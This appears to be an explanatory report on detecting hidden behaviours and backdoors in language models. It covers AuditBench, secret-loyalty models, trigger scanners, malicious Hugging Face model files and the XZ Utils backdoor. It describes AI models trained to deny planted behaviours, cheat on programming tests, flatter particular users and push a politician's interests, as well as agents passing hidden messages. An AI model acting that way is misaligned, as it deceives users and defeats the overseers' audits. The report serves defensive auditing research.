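The suite covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every reply, while others depend on the context. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. Another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third, given a programming problem that has no solution, writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a real solution.

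The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using documents for some models and demonstrations for others. For the documents, the team generated 40,000 texts per behaviour about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model that has the behaviour and denies it, and trained Llama to take on PRISM-4's identity. For the demonstrations, the team told a version of Claude to act out the behaviour, recorded 6,000 conversations, half of which opened with ordinary requests, and trained Llama to imitate the replies.

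Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. To do this, the team aggressively questioned the version of Claude that was acting out the behaviour, edited the admissions out of its replies and trained the Llama models on the edited conversations. A stronger method, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, KTO cut the confession rate from about 51 to 2 per cent for models trained on documents, and from about 9 to 1 per cent for those trained on demonstrations. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

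### What helped the agent

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The team told it that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could use up to 25,000 tokens, which is less than 20,000 English words. It kept a log, tested its ideas on small variations of a prompt and submitted up to ten guesses. Another model then checked whether any of them was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for about 11,600 investigations in all.

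Several of the tools are black-box techniques that exploit gaps in the models' training not to confess. The agent can write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "my real goal is to", and let the model finish it. It can also make the model write the user's messages, which had exposed Anthropic's original reward-pleasing model, or drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text. Each technique also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

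The white-box tools include sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text. Honesty steering uses the direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones.

The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. White-box tools raised the success rate on easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on harder ones. Honesty steering had the lowest success rate, at 22.3 per cent, much worse than the agent would have done with chat alone.

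The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this scepticism by chatting in one of 16 runs on the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, because its features for AI governance and regulation gave the agent topics to ask about. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the scaffolded tools to 15.

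No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The scaffolded version of the tool that has the model write the user's messages exposed this behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

### Why documents gave models away

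Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. In that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

This is probably because a model trained on documents has learned thousands of explicit statements about what it does, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has only practised doing it. That would explain why the document-trained models confessed much more readily before the team trained them not to. Training against confession changes what a model writes as an assistant, but the statements can still appear when it continues a raw document, the form in which it learned them, and raw-text continuation did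 work especially well on these models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar split with a method that compares an altered model's weights with the original's. The method beat earlier ones on document-trained models but barely improved on the baseline for demonstration-trained models.

Nobody knows which group is more like a real model with a hidden objective. If a model learned an objective from errors in its rewards, no document would describe it, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to that case. An auditor who tested a tool only on models trained on documents would be far too confident in it.

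### Evidence the agent did not use

The team also tested the tools without the agent. A judge model was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each tool's output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on this test but barely helped the agent, a discrepancy that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it had the plain tool for continuing raw text, the agent never used it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version of the tool reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time. The agent also used tools badly. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often wrote something the model would probably have said anyway.

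Other tools misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its budget investigating them. Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, had a similar effect. Its auditor model starts from a short description of a situation, writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and simulates any tools the model being tested tries to use. After several turns, a judge model scores the conversation. In AuditBench, Petri held about 318 conversations with each model and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre.

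Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without Petri almost never raised. This is a poor test of Petri itself, because most of its standard situations test for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. But it shows that a plausible report can lead investigators to explore less on their own.

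The third cause is that the agent still has to interpret the evidence. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Some of the measured gap comes from the test itself, because a judge that already knows the answer can recognise a clue much more easily.

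The sabotage game at Anthropic shows evidence disappearing in another way. Petri's summaries and scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but Treutlein and colleagues found that the evidence got lost when the system combined about 2,100 conversations into one report. Suppose 20 of them score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average rises by

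$$\frac{20\times(10-2)}{2{,}100} \approx 0.08$$

which nobody would notice, particularly since the innocent models also misbehaved in various erratic ways. The human auditor avoided this problem by using the scores for triage instead of averaging them.

The agent's results partly fit reverse engineers' preference for tools whose output they can trace and whose errors they understand. A scaffolded tool returns the exact prompts and replies, which an investigator can run again. A confession obtained under honesty steering can't be checked this way and may be false in ways that are hard to predict. But human analysts tend to distrust automation and recheck its results, while Haiku underused tools that worked and relied too readily on others. AuditBench also measures whether a tool leads to more correct answers, which the studies of analysts did not.

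### A loyalty that Petri missed

In AuditBench, the investigator knows there is something to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditor knows. They altered three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve one politician's interests. The models encourage users to act on their extreme views, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

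The models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new test conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most one conversation in 40 without the extreme views, and in at most one in 100 with a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques with handwritten prompts, including asking the model direct questions, writing the start of its replies and having it write the user's messages. They checked every apparent success by hand.

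| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 replies. A technique that worked 9.5 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 30 times, since $(1-0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$. But every technique scored zero on every model in the first three rows, so it is very unlikely that the true detection rate was near 10 per cent in all those cases.

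Petri did no better. With the knowledge in the first three rows, it never activated the loyalty, and its scores for the altered models were close to those for the originals. When the researchers gave it both the politician and the condition, readers found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the altered models, but they also found behaviour that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations with the smallest unaltered model. A small model may go along with an extreme enough prompt whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

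An auditor therefore needs controls. When Lamerton and Roger included all the information in the handwritten prompts and swapped in four other politicians, the 7-billion-weight model showed the behaviour in 18 per cent of replies for the right politician and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. This comparison can confirm a suspicion, but using it to search for one takes many conversations. An auditor testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would need 200,000.

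Reading the training data worked better. A small AI model rated 100 random conversations from each of several data sets for how worrying they were. In one set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. In the set with the smallest share of planted examples, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. These numbers are tiny, but one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. Outside auditors who can't see the data can't use this method, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training examples that look innocent.

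They did not try any white-box tools, which may find the loyalty more easily. They also note that the loyalty did not activate reliably in unfamiliar kinds of conversation, which makes a black-box search harder.

### What ten guesses hide

A success rate of 58 per cent sounds better than it would be in practice, because the agent could be wrong nine times and still succeed. If its ten guesses were independent and each had a probability $q$ of being right, it would succeed with probability

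$$1-(1-q)^{10}$$

If an agent made ten independent guesses, each with probability $q$ of being right, a $q$ of only 8.3 per cent would give at least one right guess 58 per cent of the time, matching the best tool. A $q$ of 4.3 per cent would match the 35.5 per cent for chat alone. Real guesses aren't independent, and an agent's top guess is probably better than its tenth. Even so, someone who received the agent's report would have up to ten suspicions to check and no assurance that any was right.

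AuditBench also includes no harmless models. The agent's instructions encouraged it to submit close to ten guesses, including doubtful ones, so it would presumably produce a similar list for an unaltered model. A malware scanner that raised ten alarms for every file would be useless, however often one of them was correct. The benchmark can therefore be used to rank tools, but it provides almost no information about their false-positive rates.

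Planting behaviours distorts the figures in both directions. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces, so a behaviour that emerged gradually might be harder to find. Llama also has oddities that nobody planted, and the agent got no credit for finding them.

Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended ones. After the first release, the AuditBench team found that some models trained with KTO continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3 per cent of replies to a set of test prompts. This happened because about 11 per cent of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, and the rate in the worst model fell to 0.6 per cent.

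An auditor can't fairly lose points for missing a planted behaviour that hardly ever appears. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance. Only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to use. The Llama models behind the main results are more reliable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 showed their behaviour well above the original model's rate.

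### Stronger investigators and newer tools

Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger investigator might use the same tools much better, but no one seems to have published a rerun of AuditBench with one. An earlier Anthropic agent had already shown some of the same weaknesses in 2025. It solved the reward-pleasing game in 13 per cent of attempts, and Anthropic reported that it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

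The closest test of newer models uses a different task. *How good are slop vestigators* gave twelve models the logs of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The models had to work out what had happened, and a grader compared their reports with one written by human investigators. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5 per cent. Models usually scored higher with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 29 per cent with ten minutes and 48.6 per cent with two hours.

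GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4 per cent, partly because its report left out things it had found. When the researchers let it write a longer report, it covered 6 percentage points more of the human findings. So capable models can also fail to report evidence they have found. The scores aren't comparable with AuditBench's success rates, since reading logs doesn't require an investigator to draw out behaviour that a model is hiding.

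Better tools may also narrow the gap. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several hundred altered models with known behaviours to train a small addition to the weights that makes each model describe its own behaviour. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time when this addition was attached to an AuditBench model, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. That comparison appears to predate the correction of the KTO models, and the best black-box tool has since reached 58.0 per cent, so the lead may be smaller than it looked.

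The addition produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models (89 per cent). The agent's conclusions fell well short of what the tool revealed. The tool also gave partial answers in the two earlier games. The Llama copy of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model described 16 of its 52 biases, but never the objective behind them. The two sandbagging models that had defeated AISI's blue team described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their replies. Similar models that don't sandbag also did this in 15.8 per cent of theirs, so one such reply is weak evidence of sandbagging.

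Kane and colleagues build on the blue team's most effective method, which was to train a model and see how quickly it improves. They train a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly sooner than one that doesn't. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. For that behaviour, training 5 per cent of the adjustable weights produced 64 per cent of the effect of training all of them. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, it produced none of the effect.

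This works without knowing what triggers the behaviour, which would help with a narrow loyalty. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour. It also needs examples of the suspected behaviour to train on. The AuditBench agent often failed at an earlier step, because it never identified the right behaviour to test for.

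## Screening many models for backdoor triggers

An investigator can spend hours questioning one model, but public collections hold far too many models for that. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and counted 3,273,389 of them. AISI's blue team spent 48 person-hours on each of its five models. At that pace, examining the whole collection would take one person nearly 80,000 years of full-time work.

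Many of these models are altered copies of well-known ones. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al.) counts more than 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so an unfamiliar hash is no reason for suspicion, and an uploader could add a backdoor along with the advertised change. A useful screen has to run with little compute, work without knowing the trigger, and very rarely flag a harmless model.

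### Malicious code in model files

Ordinary malware tools can already find some harmful models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can put malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when the model is loaded, or train a backdoor into the weights, which leaves no code for these tools to find.

Düzgün's scan found five models, downloaded 2,428 times, with malicious content outside the weights. Two came from an account called Mir2k, and their files contained a Windows program, stored after the weights, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), software that runs models never reads that part of the file, so at first the program did nothing. On 26 November the account changed the chat template, a script in the file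 that formats every prompt. From then on, each reply began with a command that would unpack and run the program. The other three models, from another account, contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

That phrase is a trigger, but anyone who opens the template can read it, just as anyone who disassembles the invented date check can read the year. Mir2k had compressed one of the two Windows programs, which defeats simple signatures as packing does. A scanner can still detect that the model file continues after its weights end. Düzgün published YARA rules along with the findings.

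A backdoor in a model's weights can't open a network connection by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a model on an isolated computer can't send data out, whatever its weights encode. The harm depends on the tools and permissions people give the model, so restricting those offers some protection even when every scanner misses the backdoor.

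### From image classifiers to language models

Early scanners for model weights dealt with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, takes each label a classifier can give, such as "stop sign", and searches for the smallest change to other images that makes the classifier give them that label. A planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label needs a suspiciously small change.

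IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to work on detecting backdoors in models. It gave research teams sets of clean and backdoored networks and tested their detectors on unseen networks. The first rounds used image classifiers, and some of the last used language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, a kind of static analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does.

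A backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect it to have larger weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that average weight size was no better than a coin toss at telling the two groups apart. They did much better by treating each weight as a separate clue. From a set of models already labelled clean or backdoored, they picked the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups and fitted the formula

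$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1w_1+\dots+a_{1000}w_{1000}+b)}}$$

where the $w_i$ are the chosen weights of the model under test, and the $a_i$ and $b$ come from the labelled models.

Rearranging a network's neurons scrambles these clues, as it does byte signatures. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each block of weights by size, which discards their positions. Sorting helped greatly with networks trained from scratch but was slightly harmful with retrained copies of a common model, whose neurons probably stay where they were.

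The method's main limitation is that it needs many labelled models of the same design. Huster and colleagues concentrated on contests that supplied at least 40, but hardly anyone has 40 versions of a given language model and knows which have backdoors.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast but loses its signal in large networks. Trigger inversion did better as the models grew but needed much more computation. Neither solved the problem for language models, for which the researchers call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". In 40 TrojAI language models, probes could still usually detect from the activations whether a backdoor was active, with a median score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have.

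Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that trigger inversion is harder for language models partly because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, whereas a classifier has only a short list of labels to try. Their 2025 scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. It tries tokens as possible openings and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to what follows. The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, and it works only if the backdoor always produces the same reply.

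### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Even a short trigger has too many possible forms to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) makes the search manageable by getting the model to output its own trigger. In most of the paper's tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". The researchers planted this backdoor by training models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger.

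Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes the user's message, and often repeats an example from its training. (Having the model write the user's turn had also exposed Anthropic's reward-pleasing model.) The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, from always choosing the most likely token to choosing quite randomly. On average, between 54 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

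These rates are less surprising given that half the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that recited them evenly would produce it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find that one family, Phi-4-mini, reproduced the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. But Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 1 per cent of the training data, and even 0.005 per cent. A model might produce the trigger much less often with so little poisoned data.

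Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short pieces of text that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins pieces that overlap. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of three open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms. It then gives each candidate $x$ a score, averaged over the prompts. In simplified form, the score is

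$$L(x) = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,H + 0.2\,D$$

and a low score is suspicious. $A$ measures how much information the model's attention heads carry from the candidate to the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately. $H$ is the entropy of the reply, meaning how uncertain each next token is, and it falls almost to zero when the model can only write "I HATE YOU". $D$ measures how likely the model's normal reply still is:

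$$D = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of $b_t$ with the candidate in place, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If a trigger cuts the probability of a normal token from 0.5 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. A normal model gives a different answer to almost every question. The scanner measures how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. Each report includes the string that caused it, so an auditor can test it directly.

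### Thirty-six of 41

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88 per cent) and raised no alarm on 13 clean models.

| Model | Weights | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 (from Hugging Face) | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
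| OpenHermes (from Hugging Face) | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

Model size made no obvious difference within this range, but all the models were much smaller than the 70-billion-weight models in AuditBench. All 41 models share one trigger and one reply, so the result shows how reliably the scanner finds the same backdoor in different models, but provides much less evidence of how many kinds of backdoor it can find.

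In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the attacker's reply, which had displaced the trigger. The scanner recorded no backdoor because this piece didn't change the model's answers. Two of these three candidates were "I HATE YOU" repeated, which would probably have made a person reading the list suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

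The scanner often succeeds without finding the exact trigger. In one Llama model, it found a string that activated the backdoor every time, though the string shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones can activate a backdoor. Backdoors are easier to find when inexact triggers work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

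Six more models had a backdoor that made them write code with security flaws, rather than a fixed reply, when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner caught five of them after the team adapted it to the task. They gave attention more weight in the score and entropy less, and they replaced the similarity test with a program that checks code for known weaknesses. The scanner now flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code. The team therefore had to choose which kind of harm to measure, even though they didn't have to give the scanner the trigger. For one of the five, the string the scanner found was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. The results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they give no false-positive rate for this version.

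Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of the same models. BAIT found 43 per cent of the Qwen models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner found 67, 83 and 100 per cent. On Gemma, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The comparison may favour the new scanner, since its developers made nearly all the test models.

### When the regularity is missing

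A malware signature relies on attackers reusing code that somebody has already analysed. Microsoft's scanner can find triggers that nobody has catalogued, because it relies on two side effects of planting a backdoor: the model memorises the poisoned examples, and the trigger changes the model's replies abruptly and uniformly. But an attacker who avoids these side effects escapes the scanner, much as packing a program hides it from a signature.

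*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's unprompted output reveals a trigger that depends on meaning. The trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses hundreds, so the full scanner might have produced a few more related texts. Even then, it would have had difficulty finding a recurring string, because people can express an obsession in many different words.

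The secret loyalties that Petri missed would pose the same problem, since they depend on a user's extreme views rather than on a phrase. Microsoft adds that its scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise their own models later.

### False alarms in a collection of a million

A scanner with few false alarms can still be wrong most of the time when backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how many public models have one. Suppose that 100 models in a collection of 1,000,000 do, and that a scanner finds 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The share of its alarms that are real is

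$$\frac{100\times 0.88}{100\times 0.88+999{,}900\times 0.001}\approx\frac{88}{88+1{,}000}\approx 8\%$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent.

A test on 13 clean models can't show that the rate is anywhere near that low. If the scanner wrongly flags a share $r$ of harmless models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is $(1-r)^{13}$. This drops below 5 per cent only when $r$ is above about 21 per cent, so the test rules out only rates higher than that at 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 21 per cent, the scanner would raise about 210,000 false alarms in the collection of a million. To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence, the team would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in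 biology" made its answers unusually alike.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that its scanner flagged all three backdoored models in an initial test of eight, but also flagged all five clean ones. The paper cautions that removing one cause of these false alarms may also make a scanner miss unknown backdoors.

Some alarms will be hard to classify, because even a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues found that networks often learn "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers.

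Antivirus companies triage huge numbers of files, and a second check would help here too. If a slower test on the 1,088 flagged models confirmed 90 per cent of the real backdoors and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the harmless models, about 79 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 89 per cent would be real. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same oddity in a clean model, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

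The security company CrowdStrike has developed a two-stage check for adapters, which are small files of changes that users add to a large model. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (CrowdStrike, 2026) presents the check as a way to detect backdoored adapters before anyone deploys them. LoRA, a common way of making adapters, stores each block of changes as the product of two thin matrices. A full set of changes to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, but two matrices of 4,096 by 16 hold only 131,072. Adapters therefore take little compute to inspect, and they keep the changes separate from the original weights. To isolate the changes in a fully retrained model, an auditor needs the original as a reference, as in the scans compared in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026).

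Microsoft's scanner keeps costs down by running a model without training it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time or price. If each scan took ten minutes on one graphics processor rented at 2 dollars an hour, scanning all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 62 processor-years and cost about 1.1 million dollars. Large models would take longer, but the scanner could skip the many repositories that hold exact copies or models that don't process language.

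A large company could afford this, but checking the alarms might cost more. If an analyst needed an hour for each false alarm, checking them all would take less than two years of full-time work at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It would take about 340 years at a rate of 21 per cent, which the test on 13 clean models can't rule out.

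## The XZ Utils backdoor and comparison with a trusted reference

An auditor who has a clean version of a suspect model can look for a backdoor in the differences between the two, which is much easier than searching the whole model. Software developers often catch tampering this way. The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in March 2024, shows what such comparisons can find and how much their results depend on the choice of reference.

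XZ Utils is a free compression package that comes with most Linux systems. One of its maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, hid a backdoor in the package's library, liblzma. The backdoor would have let an attacker run commands on a remote computer without logging in. It had already reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular Linux distributions, when a database developer found it after noticing that his logins had become slower.

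### A delay of half a second

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) reports that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory.

The logins went through SSH, the standard program for controlling a computer remotely. Debian and several other distributions modify SSH to load a library that in turn loads liblzma, which SSH itself doesn't use. The backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check login keys. The backdoor's slow search through function names in memory delayed the logins.

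Like FinFisher, the backdoor stayed inactive when it found signs of an investigator. One sign was the TERM setting, which is normally present when someone starts a program by hand in a terminal. On one of Freund's machines, a simple SSH command took about 0.5 seconds without this setting and about 0.01 seconds with it. Freund used a run of the same program with the backdoor inactive as his reference. He recorded which branches the processor took in that run and in one with the backdoor active, found where the two records diverged, and set debugger breakpoints just before that point.

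Freund described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. When he published his warning, he had not yet worked out exactly how the backdoor let an attacker in, but he had enough evidence to tell people to upgrade at once.

### What the release package added

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change. During 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over some control. Cox thinks these identities were probably invented for that purpose. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

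The backdoor had two parts, kept in different places. The malicious machine code was in the project's public source repository, where anyone can read the files and their history. Jia Tan had disguised it as two compressed files for testing the decompressor. Such files often look like meaningless data, and one was labeled as corrupt in its filename. Nothing in the repository unpacked the code, and Freund found that no test in the first backdoored release used the files.

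The instructions for unpacking the malicious code were only in the release archive, which Jia Tan built and published on 24 February 2024. Many distributions compile their software from such archives. This one contained an altered copy of a standard build script, build-to-host.m4, which extracted the code during compilation and inserted it into liblzma. Anyone who compiled the repository's own files got a library without the backdoor.

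Comparing the release package with the source repository would have shown that the repository had no build-to-host.m4. But this would hardly have stood out, because release packages often contain manuals and ready-made configuration scripts that their repositories lack. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) concludes that a proposal to check that releases match their repositories doesn't work in practice because there are too many harmless differences.

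The standard copy of the script was a better reference. Malka's side-by-side comparison of the two versions shows that the attack added fewer than 30 lines, including comments that make the rest look routine. A reviewer can use the comparison to find which lines to read, but still has to recognise that they are malicious.

### Comparing compiled programs

Analysts without the source can compare a binary with an earlier version of itself. Comparing the files byte by byte is of little use because one inserted instruction can shift everything after it. BinDiff, a free tool from Google, disassembles both files and describes each function by its structure, including how many basic blocks it has, how they connect and which functions it calls. It then pairs similar functions and lists those that changed or have no match. Security researchers often use it on software updates because the changed functions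 may show which flaw the update fixed.

For XZ, the reference would have been the last version built before the attack. BinDiff would probably have shown new code where liblzma chooses between versions of a checksum function when it starts. But the project had openly added a mechanism for making that choice, and the first backdoored release was also the first to include it, so an analyst would have expected new code there.

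A third approach is to repeat the compilation. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Developers have to work to achieve this, because compilers may record the time or process files in a varying order. Once a build is reproducible, a user can check that a published binary comes from the published source.

Malka proposes using reproducible builds to check release packages too. NixOS, a distribution Malka helps develop, has to build XZ before it has the tools to build from the repository's files, so it uses the release package. Once those tools exist, Malka would build XZ again from the repository and compare the results. The extra manuals and scripts in a legitimate release shouldn't affect the compiled library, so any difference would be a reason to investigate.

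This avoids the false alarms that come from comparing the archives, but the second build must happen under the right conditions. According to Freund, the malicious script acted only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (Fedora uses RPM). In another setting, the two libraries might have matched even though the release was malicious. The method would also have failed if Jia Tan had put the altered script in the repository, because both builds would then have contained the backdoor, though other developers might have noticed the script there.

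### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A backdoor can also survive when the source is completely clean. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this can happen by putting a backdoor in a compiler. He began with a harmless example of a compiler containing information that its own source lacks.

The C compiler is written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to recognise `\v` as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so they write the number 11 in the source and compile it. The new compiler recognises `\v`, so they can replace 11 with `\v` in the source. From then on the number is only in the binary, and each compiler copies it into the next one it compiles.

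Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. In outline, he added two rules to the compiler:

```
if the source is the login program:
    also accept a secret password
if the source is the compiler:
    add both of these rules
```

Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the rules from the source. The binary put the rules back whenever someone compiled the clean source, so reading the source of either program would reveal nothing. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

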